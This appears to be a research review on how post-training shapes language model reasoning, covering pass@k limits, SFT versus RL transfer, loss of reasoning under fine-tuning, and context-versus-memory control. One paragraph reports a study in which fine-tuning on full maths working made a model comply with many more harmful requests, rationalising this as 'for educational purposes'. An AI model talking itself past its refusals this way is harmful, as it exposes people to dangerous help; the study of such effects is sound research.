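S(K) = Σₖ (pass@K − pass@k) / [(K − 1)(1 − pass@1)]

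The sum runs from k = 1 to K − 1. The sharpening tax is the base model's S(K) minus the post-trained model's S(K). With K = 128, it was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

A positive tax doesn't always mean that the post-trained model solves fewer problems. Suppose a base model succeeds on 10% of tries at every task and its post-trained version succeeds on 50%. Both will solve almost every task within 128 tries, and the post-trained model is plainly better. But S(128) is about 0.08 for the base model and 0.02 for the post-trained one, so the tax is 0.06. The pass@128 scores are better evidence than the tax of whether the post-trained model solves fewer problems.

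The comparison also covers whole post-training pipelines, so it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, and the researchers switched off the models' extended thinking in the main tests. In a more controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Pass@1 rose from 20.7% to 46.5%, while pass@128 fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. When they made sampling during training more random for puzzles the model kept failing and less random for those it had mastered, pass@1 reached 61.1% and pass@128 reached 69.7%. This recovered most of the loss in pass@128, but the original model still solved more puzzles within 128 tries.

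### What a finite number of tries can show

A single sound solution refutes the claim that the base model could not solve a problem, but supporting that claim is much harder. After 256 failures in a row, the model's chance of solving the problem on any one try (p) could still be as high as 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level, and after 1,024 failures it could be 0.3%. If p is 0.5%, the model has a 28% chance of failing all 256 tries. Results at k = 256 therefore support the claim that the model rarely solves a problem much better than the claim that it never does. The rewrite-grammar experiment could support a stronger claim only because it combined tens of thousands of failures with pre-training data that the researchers had generated themselves.

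No number of failures would prove that p is zero, and theoretical work such as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that it never is. But in practice, sampling settings can make an answer impossible. Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both used a common setting that discards the least likely tokens at each step, which together hold roughly 5% of the probability. If a solution needs one of those tokens, the model can't write it under that setting, however many tries it gets. Pass@k therefore depends on the prompt, the sampling settings and the limit on answer length as well as on the model.

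It also leaves out the work of finding the right answer. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of success, and someone still has to recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones. A majority vote would almost certainly choose a wrong one. Rare successes are valuable when answers are easy to check, as with formal proofs or programs that come with tests, and Oh and colleagues argue that open scientific problems may call for this kind of search. For most other uses, an ability that succeeds once in 10,000 tries is useless, and training that raises the rate to one in two makes it usable, even if the base model could already have written every solution.

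## Do reasoning gains carry over to other subjects and survive further training?

A gain on problems a model has practised is worth more if it carries over to other subjects and survives further training. Researchers have studied both questions mainly by comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In 2025 the usual summary of their results was that models memorise under supervised fine-tuning and generalise under reinforcement learning. Experiments from 2026 suggest that much of the difference came from the length of training and the choice of example solutions.

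### Where the claim came from

The claim takes its wording from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. One of the paper's two tasks was a card game in which the player combines the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a king, a 9, a 3 and a 2, for example, 10 + 9 + 3 + 2 works under the training rule, but the test rule requires something like (13 − 9) × 3 × 2. The other task was navigating city streets, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

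The researchers took an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that already had some fine-tuning on these tasks and trained it further with either reward training or supervised fine-tuning. Reward training raised accuracy under the new card rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, and accuracy with the new directions from 80.8% to 91.8%. More supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy to 3.4% under the new card rule and 1.3% with the new directions.

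The model could handle "left" and "right" before the extra fine-tuning, so the fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is forgetting rather than a failure to apply something learned to other tasks. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, point out that many comparisons of the two methods measure how well a model keeps old abilities and give little evidence of whether it gains new ones.

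In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models on more realistic subjects. They found that success in maths often did not extend to science, coding, planning or following instructions. When they trained Qwen3-14B on maths alone, reward training also improved it in other subjects, while supervised fine-tuning often weakened its general abilities.

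### Transfer can fall before it rises

Ren and colleagues repeated the supervised half of that experiment, then continued training. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 20,480 maths problems with long solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct answers. After one pass through the data, the results resembled those of Huan and colleagues. Accuracy rose from 14.7% to 44.3% on AIME 2024 but by less than three points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the IFEval score for following instructions dropped by ten points.

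After eight passes, the model did better than the base model on all of these. The table gives averages over three runs, in per cent except for the last row. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| | Base model | 20 updates | 80 updates (one pass) | 640 updates (eight passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8 | 68.2 | 90.6 | 95.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 54.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 63.4 |
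| IFEval | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 68.4 |
| Tokens per GPQA answer | 1,000 | 23,300 | 17,000 | 9,000 |

In the paper's main results, GPQA accuracy rose from 44.1% to 63.3% and LiveCodeBench from 37.5% to 55.1%, even though the training data covered neither science nor programming. These results use a single run and a slightly higher base score.

The last row helps to explain the dip. After 20 updates, the average answer to a science question was 23,300 tokens long and the limit was 32,768, so many answers were probably cut off. The model had learned to write answers as long as the example solutions before it learned to finish them. Some of the apparent failure to transfer therefore came from unfinished answers. Ren and colleagues saw the same dip and recovery when they trained on programming problems instead, and when they used a model from IBM. But scores fell again in most subjects, including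 maths, when they doubled the learning rate, did not reduce it over time and trained for 16 passes.

### What the example solutions contribute

The same group then varied the training solutions and kept the length of training fixed. The table shows Qwen3-14B's accuracy, in per cent, after training on each kind of solution.

| Training solutions | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
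|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Maths, full working | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Maths, final summary only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Maths, short human solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, full working | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Training on the Countdown number puzzle, which needs only the four basic operations, nearly tripled the model's AIME score and helped more than training on summaries of real maths solutions. Ren and colleagues think the model learned procedures such as trying an approach, checking it and going back. It can't have learned competition maths from Countdown, so it must have had that knowledge already, which fits the elicitation view. Countdown training also raised MATH-500 accuracy from 77.8% to 91.5%. In the opening-token experiment, starting the base model's answer with "Alright," produced a rise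 of similar size.

InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger but weaker at maths, gained almost nothing on MATH-500 from the same puzzles (53.7% to 54.5%). Size also mattered within the Qwen3 family. When the researchers trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on the full maths solutions, its MATH-500 score fell from 58.9% to 56.2% and its GPQA score from 14.3% to 9.4%. At the end of training, its AIME answers still averaged about 30,000 tokens, and on a number theory problem it repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times. The 14B model was much better at predicting where words such as "wait" and "alternatively" appear in a solution. The small model had apparently learned to calculate in the style of the examples without learning when to change approach.

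Training on the short human solutions, which often skip steps, made the model worse at nearly everything. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' low quality. But these solutions also differ most from how a Qwen model writes, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

Training on full working also made the models less safe. GPT-4.1 judged that Qwen3-14B fully complied with 20.0% of 300 harmful requests before training, 23.3% after training on summaries and 53.7% after training on full working. The two training sets had the same questions and final solutions, so the gap between the last two figures came from the working. The model's reasoning often included a justification for complying, such as "for educational purposes". The model may have carried over a habit of working around obstacles from maths and applied it to refusals, which would be different from the broad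 misbehaviour that some narrow training causes.

Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. It reached 51.2% on GPQA and 19.7% on AIME, well below supervised fine-tuning. This shows that the ranking from 2025 can reverse, but not that supervised fine-tuning is the better method, because it used a stronger model's solutions and the two runs used different amounts of computation.

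### Matching the number of attempts

The original comparisons were also unbalanced because a model in GRPO typically makes eight attempts at each question, while the supervised training set usually has one solution per question. Hou and colleagues corrected for this in experiments with Qwen2.5-7B and about 17,400 maths problems.

With one solution per question, supervised fine-tuning did about as well as reward training in maths but worse elsewhere. Over twelve other tasks, the base model averaged 33.8 and the reward-trained model 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning raised the base model's average to 34.9 when the solutions came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and to 38.7 when they came from the reward-trained model.

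Two of the twelve tasks, MMLU-Pro and a variant of it, account for about 70% of the gap between supervised fine-tuning (34.9) and reward training (43.8). On those two, the marking program probably could not read most answers from the model fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's solutions. On the other ten tasks, the averages are 37.5 for the base model, 41.7 after supervised fine-tuning and 44.7 after reward training. Reward training still led, but by three points instead of nine, so much of what looked like memorising was probably a problem with the format of the answers.

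The researchers then enlarged the supervised training set, first to match the number of correct attempts the model had made during reward training (about 39,600), and then to match the number of all its attempts, correct or wrong (about 138,300). With the larger set, fine-tuning on the reward-trained model's attempts gave an average of 43.7, practically the same as reward training. A mixture with 10% of Qwen3-14B's attempts gave 44.4. The evidence supports a tie between this mixture and reward training, because the mixture's lead of 0.6 points is about one standard error and the researchers trained each model only once. Hou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that supervised fine-tuning can transfer even better than reward training.

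The tie also depends on whose attempts the model copies. When all 138,300 attempts came from Qwen3-14B, the average was only 36.7. Attempts from this stronger model came closer when the starting point was Qwen3-8B-Base, at 39.7 against 42.5. The attempts that produced the tie came from a model that had already gone through reward training. The experiment therefore shows that enough example answers can pass on the gains from reward training, but not that developers could have skipped that training.

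### Rare methods

Hou and colleagues think extra attempts help because they include rare ways of solving a problem. Suppose one attempt in a hundred uses a parity argument, which depends on whether a number is odd or even. One attempt at each of 1,000 problems gives about 10 examples, and eight attempts at each give about 80. The researchers had a language model label the methods in the training solutions, and it found 138, most of them uncommon. More of the uncommon ones appeared often enough to matter in the larger training sets.

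One experiment tested whether the rare methods matter by leaving them out of the training data. The model then gave 40 correct answers that used a rare method on MMLU-Pro, compared with 108 after training on ordinary data. On the variant of MMLU-Pro, it gave 21 compared with 84. Attempts to use such methods fell much less, from 550 to 455 on MMLU-Pro and from 589 to 431 on the variant, so training on examples of rare methods mainly made the attempts more successful. However, these are counts and not overall scores, and a general drop in accuracy would also have lowered them, so the link between rare methods and transfer is plausible but not settled.

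They also prove a result about a one-layer transformer trained for a single step. Each training question contains K clues, each leading to a different correct answer, and each test question contains only one of those clues. Reward training accepts any correct answer, so in this model it learns to use all the clues equally. Supervised fine-tuning learns the clues whose answers make up at least 1/log K of the examples, but is right at most half the time on clues whose answers make up less than 1/K. If K is 1,000, the two thresholds are about 14% and 0.1%. In the pass@k experiments, real reward training was less even than the theorem assumes and usually concentrated on solutions that were already common.

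More computation can't replace the variety. Three passes through the 39,600 correct attempts used almost as much computation as one pass through the full set, but the model did worse outside maths. This seems to contradict Ren and colleagues, who found that eight passes through 2,500 solutions beat one pass through 20,000 by 59.9% to 46.8% on GPQA. But their model had to learn a long style of reasoning from a stronger model, which takes repetition, whereas the best data in the other experiment came from a closely related model. When Ren and colleagues kept the number of passes at eight, 20,000 solutions did better than 2,500.

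### Deduction, induction and abduction

If procedures carry over more readily than subject knowledge, training on abstract puzzles should help models with ordinary questions. *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (Cao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this separately for deduction, induction and abduction, which means reasoning back to the best explanation. The study trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on example solutions from two larger models. The deduction tasks involved finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and the induction tasks involved continuing number sequences. The abduction tasks involved working out which facts would have to be true for a given goal to hold.

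The researchers then tested the student models on detective puzzles, everyday explanations, logic problems in plain English and fact-checking. Gains were concentrated in a few of the tests, and the largest was 14.60 points. Training on deduction helped slightly more on average than training on the other kinds of reasoning. Qwen3-8B averaged 70.14 after deduction, 69.49 after induction and 69.34 after abduction, taking the best of several training methods for each. Training on all three together gave 69.04. Although the detective puzzles call for abduction, Qwen3-8B solved more of them after training on deduction (44.5%) than after training on abduction (38.6%).

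In an example from Cao and colleagues, a problem stated that Antarctica lies on the South Shetland Islands. The original Qwen3-8B relied on actual geography instead. After training in deduction, the model's reasoning flagged the premise as possibly false but still used it. If this happened regularly, it would mean that training in logic also changes how a model uses its context, but the paper presents the example only as an illustration.

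As in Hou and colleagues' experiments, a stronger teacher did not always produce a better student. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 58.70 with solutions from a larger Llama model and 54.79 with solutions from a Qwen model, although the Llama teacher had solved only 33% of the deduction problems and the Qwen teacher 82%. The researchers kept solutions with wrong answers. The 98,000 wrong attempts in the other study also helped. These results suggest that full working in a familiar style can matter more for transfer than a correct final answer.

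### When fine-tuning removes the working

Companies may fine-tune a released reasoning model on their own questions and answers, which seldom include separate reasoning. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four open reasoning models on chemistry questions and answers without separate reasoning. During training, they tracked how often each model still wrote a complete, non-empty block of reasoning before its answer.

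For Qwen3-8B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-7B, that share fell to zero on chemistry questions, while their accuracy on those questions rose to between 50% and 57%. The higher accuracy hid damage that showed on GSM8K, the school maths problems. Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning on only 60% of them, and its overall accuracy was 80%. When it did reason, it was right 98% of the time, so it could evidently still reason well. It got only about half of the other problems right, though some of that difference may arise because it skipped the reasoning on harder problems.

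A small formatting detail in the training examples had a large effect. Some developers leave out the reasoning block, and others include it but leave it empty. DeepSeek's Llama-R1-8B stopped reasoning on chemistry questions entirely after training without the block, but still reasoned on 71% of them after training with an empty one. Qwen3-8B did better on GSM8K when trained without the block.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce every token of an example, so an empty reasoning block teaches it to close the block immediately. When Twist and colleagues excluded the empty block's tokens from the loss, most of the models kept much more of their reasoning. But Olmo-3-7B often stopped reasoning partway through, regardless of what the researchers tried, and it did worst after training on reasoning written by GPT-5-mini.

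### From 80.1% to 9.4%

Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026) measured a steeper loss in *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*. They started with a Qwen2.5-1.5B model that scored 80.1% on GSM8K after reward training, and fine-tuned copies of it on eight sets of commonsense questions, one set per copy. The copies then solved 9.4% of the GSM8K problems on average. After fine-tuning on a tool-use task instead, the model still solved 75.0%.

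The sharp contrast between the two kinds of task suggests that the copies had come to give short answers by default. Results from a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, point to the same explanation. After it trained on one set of multiple-choice science questions, its GSM8K score fell from 84.2% to zero, while its score on MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice test, fell less, from 65.9% to 42.0%. A model that had only become worse at arithmetic would still solve some of the school maths problems in GSM8K.

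The researchers trained the copies with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and trains an add-on, called an adapter, made of two narrow matrices B and A:

W′ = W + BA

Their own method restricts the adapter so that it has almost no effect on reasoning. They run the model on reasoning problems and collect the activations that enter each layer as the rows of a matrix H. They then allow only changes ΔW for which

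H ΔWᵀ = 0

so that the layer's output on those activations stays the same. Suppose a layer has two inputs and the activations during reasoning are always multiples of (1, 0). A change of (0, c) to a row of weights then adds nothing to the output, because 1 × 0 + 0 × c = 0. If a commonsense question produces the activation (1, 1), the same change adds c. The new task can use the second input without disturbing the reasoning.

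Real activations don't fit this pattern exactly, so the method protects the directions that hold 99% of their total squared size. In Qwen2.5-3B, this left an average of 29% to 45% of the directions free, depending on the part of the layer. The table compares several methods on that model, which scored 63.8% in maths before training on the new tasks. It shows each method's average accuracy on nine new tasks and its average maths accuracy after training on each one.

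| Method | New tasks | Maths afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 84.7% | 13.9% |
| LoRA that starts in the free directions but may leave them | 83.6% | 55.0% |
| Ordinary LoRA with some old reasoning examples mixed in | 84.5% | 60.9% |
| Training on answers the model writes after seeing demonstrations | 69.8% | 63.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, with every update projected onto the free directions | 83.9% | 63.3% |
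| LoRA confined to the free directions | 84.6% | 63.2% |

Confining the adapter worked as well as projecting every update and was about six times faster. It also protected performance on maths tests that the researchers had not used to find the free directions. Mixing in old examples is simpler and worked nearly as well here, but it was much less reliable with the 1.5B model, whose GSM8K score fell to 26.2% after one of the tasks.

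### Whether easy loss means a shallow change

Even if a little fine-tuning undoes reward training, that training may still have changed the model a lot, because abilities from pre-training aren't hard to lose either. Fang and colleagues, by contrast, describe reward training as a mild change that keeps a model close to its base version, and say that later fine-tuning easily overwrites it.

Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, shows that reasoning gains can be very easy to lose. Qwen3.5-9B-Base already solves 94.7% of a set of competition problems when its reasoning block is opened for it, but it opens the block on its own in only 39% of its answers. Sheikh fine-tuned three copies on the model's own correct solutions, so the training taught no new maths. One copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, another on 4,480 solutions once each, and the third on the first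 copy's 579 problems just as often, but with a new solution each time. After training, all three solved about 95% of the competition problems and always opened the block.

Sheikh then trained the same adapters further on everyday instructions unrelated to maths. After one pass, the copy trained on repeated solutions had dropped to 86.0%, while the other two stayed at about 95%. Twenty updates at three times the learning rate, on puzzles that gave answers without working, brought it down to 22.5%. The base model, which had not had the earlier fine-tuning, still scored 91.7% after the same updates. The repeated solutions had left the model liable to lose an ability it had gained in pre-training when it was trained further.

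The model had lost more than the habit of starting to reason, because the test opened the reasoning block for it every time. Preventing the model from ending its answer, or adding "Wait", recovered less than half of the loss, while five updates of reasoning training recovered nearly all of it. Five updates are far too few to teach competition maths, so the ability, which Sheikh calls "suppressed, not erased", must still have been in the weights in some form.

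The adapter is the likely cause. A small change dB to the matrix B changes the model's weights by dB · A, so the larger A is, the further each update to B moves them. Likewise, a larger B makes updates to A move the weights further. Repetition had enlarged both matrices, and later updates moved the weights 1.6 times as far as in the copy trained on each solution once. When Sheikh merged the adapter into the model and started a new, small one, the pass through everyday instructions did no harm. Under the harsher instruction training, the merged copy still lost 9.4 points more than the copy trained on each solution once. The explanation fits these measurements, but Sheikh has not tested it directly, and the size of the loss varied almost fivefold between runs.

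How easily an ability disappears therefore depends on the adapter, the learning rate and the style of the new answers, and is weak evidence of how deep the original change went. Better evidence is how well the model does when it does reason, and how quickly a little training restores the ability. Neither measure shows which circuits the fine-tuning disturbed. Sheikh's main results also don't cover abilities that post-training created from scratch. On an artificial skill that the base model lacked, the copy that had seen a new solution each time lost the most in later training, the reverse of the pattern in maths.

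## Can a model be taught when to follow its context and when its memory?

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Paris is in England", followed by the question "Where is Paris?" A model can answer "England" from its context or "France" from its parametric knowledge. "France" is right if the sentence is a mistake, and "England" is right if the user is writing a novel in which Paris is in England.

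A model should follow its context in some cases and its memory in others. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) points out that context varies in quality, since a retrieved document may be newer than the model's training data or may be wrong. The better source can also change within a conversation. If a user pastes in an opinion piece and asks for its main argument, the model should keep to the article. If the user then asks for criticisms of that argument, the model has to draw on its memory.

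### Context reliance rises, then falls

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on requests and good responses. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that it increases a model's reliance on context only at first, although many of the requests come with a text to work from. They fine-tuned three base models of about 7 billion parameters and regularly tested them on prompts that contradicted what the models had already learned. Some prompts contained altered biographies of real people, some described fictional world events, and others asked for a changed quotation, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy" instead of "fonder".

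Llama 2 7B's context reliance rose from 30% to 60% early in training and then fell to about 35%. On the fictional events alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before it declined. Average scores on standard tests improved throughout. The decline often began well before the end of the first pass through the data, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause. Asking the model to prioritize the context did not prevent the decline.

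Goyal and colleagues then removed different sets of examples from the training data to find the cause. Without the 5% that mentioned countries or capitals, the model still became less willing to accept a false statement about a capital. Context reliance also fell when they kept only the examples that came with a text. It barely fell when they removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could best predict without the text, but the model then scored lower on standard tests.

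Two of the paper's examples help explain this. One text says that Emmy loved playing the violin, the other that Einstein did, and each question asks which instrument the person played. The model needs the text to answer the question about Emmy, but it can answer the one about Einstein from memory. In supervised fine-tuning, an example raises the score of its correct token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The numbers below are invented.

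| | p for Emmy | Push from Emmy | p for Einstein | Push from Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Later | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Examples like Emmy dominate training at first, and the model learns to attend to the text. Once it does, it has little more to learn from these examples, and examples like Einstein dominate. The model can raise the probability of the correct answer on those by attending to the name "Einstein", which it already associates with the violin. Attention weights add up to 1, so more attention to the name leaves less for the text. The model then goes back to relying more on memory when text and memory disagree.

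Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a one-layer transformer, where the first update increases attention to the context and the second reduces it. They also found that average attention to the context rose and then fell in Llama 2, but they do not claim that this caused the change in its answers. The filtering experiment is better evidence for the explanation.

If the argument is right, adding examples whose context contradicts the model's memory should help. When the researchers added such examples, equal to 10% of the original data, the model followed the altered biographies more often. But it did no better on the quotations, and its accuracy on SQuAD, a reading test whose passages are true, fell from 76% to 62%.

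### Marking the examples that need the context

Instruction tuning can also weaken a model's use of context when nothing in the context is false. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, hid one sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asked models to retrieve it. Most of the eight instruction-tuned models made more mistakes than their base versions.

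Much of the loss disappeared when the researchers removed the chat template, the markers that label which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The models could therefore still find the sentence, but they paid less attention to the user's text when the template was present. Artificially increasing that attention raised Llama 2 13B's score from 92.1% to 93.8%. Its score without the template was 95.8%, so reduced attention probably explains only part of the loss.

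The researchers suspected that the models had learned this habit from examples they could answer without the user's text. They measured the attention from each training response to the user's words, and added a special marker to the request when it was high. Only 10% to 23% of the requests in three popular datasets received the marker. After training, a user can add the same marker to a request that depends on its context.

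They tried this with three models and three datasets, and SQuAD scores improved in all nine combinations, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Llama 2 7B gained the most on the hidden-sentence test, rising from 34% to 70% after training on one of the datasets, but GPT-4's rating of its general answers fell from 6.5 to 5.7. Training only on tasks that need the context can do more damage. When *Dancing in Chains* (2024) trained Vicuna-7B this way, the model's answers became more faithful to the context, but its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%.

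The marker leaves the decision to the user, who has to know in advance that the context deserves priority.

### Training with helpful documents

If training on examples that a model can answer from memory makes it rely less on its context, training on examples with useful new information should make it rely more. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) found that it does, but with a drawback. The study fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in law, health, economics and psychology. Each question came with eight one-sentence documents. Depending on the training run, none, four or all eight were relevant to the question, and the relevant ones always supported the correct answer.

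The researchers then tested the models on new questions with supporting documents, with no documents, and with documents that pointed to a wrong answer. The table shows the 14B model's average accuracy, in per cent.

| Documents in the test | Before fine-tuning | Trained with 0 relevant | Trained with 4 relevant | Trained with 8 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support the right answer | 85.4 | 86.3 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
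| None | 63.5 | 64.7 | 62.3 | 58.4 |
| Support a wrong answer | 36.9 | 43.0 | 30.2 | 28.5 |

The other model sizes followed the same pattern. Compared with training on irrelevant documents, training on eight relevant ones raised accuracy by 3.5 to 26.1 points when the test documents were right. It lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 6.3 points when the test included no documents, and by 14.5 to 18.0 points when the test documents were wrong. The 1.7-point loss, in the 8B model, could be due to chance.

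The unfamiliar format does not explain the loss without documents. When Uzunoglu and colleagues put eight irrelevant documents in front of each test question, the 14B model trained on relevant documents scored 58.2%, almost the same as with no documents. They conclude that a model stores less in its weights when it can read the answer in its context. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 14B model also did worse than before fine-tuning, when it had learned nothing from these questions. It seems to have become less able to use knowledge it already had.

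They also trained only the attention or only the MLP parts of the three smallest models. The models with trained attention scored 5.9 to 12.0 points lower than those with trained MLPs when given wrong documents, but 2.2 to 9.0 points higher when given supporting documents. This fits other research that links attention to retrieving information from the context and MLPs to stored facts.

A similar trade-off appeared in pre-training. The researchers trained models on the same number of tokens from books, but varied how much text the models could see at once. Accuracy on questions without supporting text peaked at a context length of 2,048 tokens and then declined. The models had at most 750 million parameters, so the best length may differ for larger ones.

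Training strengthens a model's reliance on whichever source, its context or its memory, lowers the loss. This rule fits both the fine-tuning results and the seemingly opposite decline that Goyal and colleagues found. In the fine-tuning experiment, the relevant documents were never wrong, so learning to disregard them would not have lowered the loss. A mixture of reliable and unreliable documents might have taught the models when to follow the context and when to rely on memory.

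### A switch in one layer

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, trained models to answer from either the context or memory, as instructed. Each prompt contained a statement such as "Paris is in England", a question, and an instruction either to use only the context or to ignore it. A model got credit for a question only if it answered correctly under both instructions, so a model that always followed the same source would score zero.

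After fine-tuning, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B correctly answered 85% to 95% of new questions of this kind. Llama reached about 90% after fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, and about 88% without fine-tuning when its prompt included ten examples.

The fine-tuned Llama did slightly worse on questions that needed another step, such as what country Tunis is in if London is the capital of France and Tunis is in the same country as London. The version with ten examples in its prompt lost much more accuracy. Both did badly on arithmetic with changed numbers, such as (5 + 1)/2 when the context states that 5 = 9, where the answer is 5 from context and 3 from memory.

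The researchers then used activation patching to find which layers of the fine-tuned Llama determined whether it answered from context or memory. They ran the model on two prompts that differed only in the instruction, and copied its attention outputs at the last token from one run into the other. The model's 32 layers can be combined in more than four billion ways, so they used a search method that needs far fewer runs. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the model from context to memory, and from memory to context.

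Those layers could have carried either the answer itself or only the choice of source. To find out which, the researchers used the activations after each layer to estimate how probable each answer was. When they switched the model from memory to context, the context's answer remained improbable until after layer 24. The earlier layers therefore seem to carry the choice of source, which later layers use to retrieve the answer. In further patching experiments, layer 24 was necessary for retrieving answers from either source.

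Next, they looked for the choice in the activations after layer 16, and tested whether a single direction could represent it. Let u be a direction of length 1, h the activations in the run they wanted to change, and g the activations in the other run. They replaced only the part of h that lies along u:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + (u · g)u

Everything at right angles to u stays the same, so the model should keep its information about Paris and the question. The researchers froze the model's weights and adjusted u so that this replacement made the model give the other run's answer as reliably as possible.

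Finally, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value along u themselves:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

They set c to 6 to make the model follow its context and to −6 to make it follow its memory. If the activations were only two numbers, (−4, 7), and u were (1, 0), setting c to 6 would change the activations to (6, 7).

With this one number in place of a written instruction, the fine-tuned model answered 83% of the questions correctly, compared with 95% when it had the instruction. The same direction also worked in versions of Llama that had not been trained on the task. The instruction-tuned version reached 73%, much more than with written instructions. The base model scored zero when it had only the statement and the question, which Minder and colleagues attribute to its lack of instruction training. With ten examples in its prompt, it did better than the steered fine-tuned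 model. The researchers also found similar directions in Gemma and Mistral, and each worked in that model's other versions.

The simplest explanation is that the model had already learned to switch between context and memory in pre-training, and that fine-tuning taught it to do so according to the instruction. This supports the view that fine-tuning brings out existing abilities, at least for this skill.

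The better a version of Llama was at the task, the further apart its values along u were under the two instructions, with a correlation of 0.908. This suggests that the models normally use the direction. Steering alone can't show this, because changing the value along a direction can change a model's answers even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Steering worked poorly in a base model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the task, perhaps because its weights differed most from those of the model in which they found the direction.

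The experiments covered short factual conflicts in models of up to 9 billion parameters, and steering worked best when the model could copy the answer from the context. The model never had to judge which source was more reliable, because the instruction or the researchers specified which one to use.

### The same attention heads before and after instruction tuning

Ordinary instruction tuning also seems to adjust mechanisms the model already has. Each layer's attention part consists of several units, called heads, that work in parallel. In *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), Pandere, Ranka and colleagues looked for the heads that move a model's answer towards its context or its memory, in base and instruction-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. When a single false sentence contradicted the model's memory, eight or nine of the ten most influential heads were the same before and after tuning.

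The base models followed false statements 31 to 83 percentage points less often when their top five context heads were disabled. Disabling five random heads in the same part of the network made almost no difference.

Tuning nevertheless changed the models' answers a great deal. After a sentence such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", the base models gave the false answer 65% to 87% of the time and the tuned models 22% to 37%. When a longer passage elaborated the same false claim, the tuned models gave the false answer 88% to 99% of the time. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning protects models against bare false claims but not against well-written ones.

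The wording of the prompts may exaggerate this contrast. The short prompts repeated the false sentence up to its last word, and a base model may just have completed the repetition. The longer passages contained the false answer three to five times, so repetition could have made them more persuasive than a bare claim. Still, *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) also reports that base models usually follow contradictory context at least as much as their tuned versions do. Qwen3-8B was an exception: its tuned version agreed with the context 18.1% more.

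A probe trained on a model's activations can also detect statements in the context that contradict the model's memory. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) trained such a probe, then fine-tuned the model to pay more attention to those statements. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 49.0% to 91.7% on questions with altered facts in the context. The test counted the altered fact as correct, so this training helps only when the context should override memory. A developer could instead use the probe to warn the user or look for another source.

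### Learning when evidence should outweigh memory

To learn when to abandon what it remembers, a model needs training in which sometimes its memory is right and sometimes the new evidence is. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, created such training with puzzle games and small models that they trained from scratch. In one game, a key normally opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. Even a normal lock fails to open 20% of the time, so one failure proves little. If a fraction ν of locks have changed, the probability that this one has changed after k failures is

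π(k) = ν / [ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ]

When ν is 5%, the probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Switching to the hammer is the better choice once this probability exceeds about 44%, so the best player tries the key twice before switching.

The models had learned from games whose player switched with exactly these probabilities, and they switched about as often. Reward training made their choices more consistent. After one failure, the probability of switching fell from 22% to 10%, and after two it rose from 56% to 77%. When 30% of locks had changed, switching was already the better choice after one failure, and its probability rose from 67% to 84%. The same reward therefore taught the models to rely on memory in one situation and on new evidence in another.

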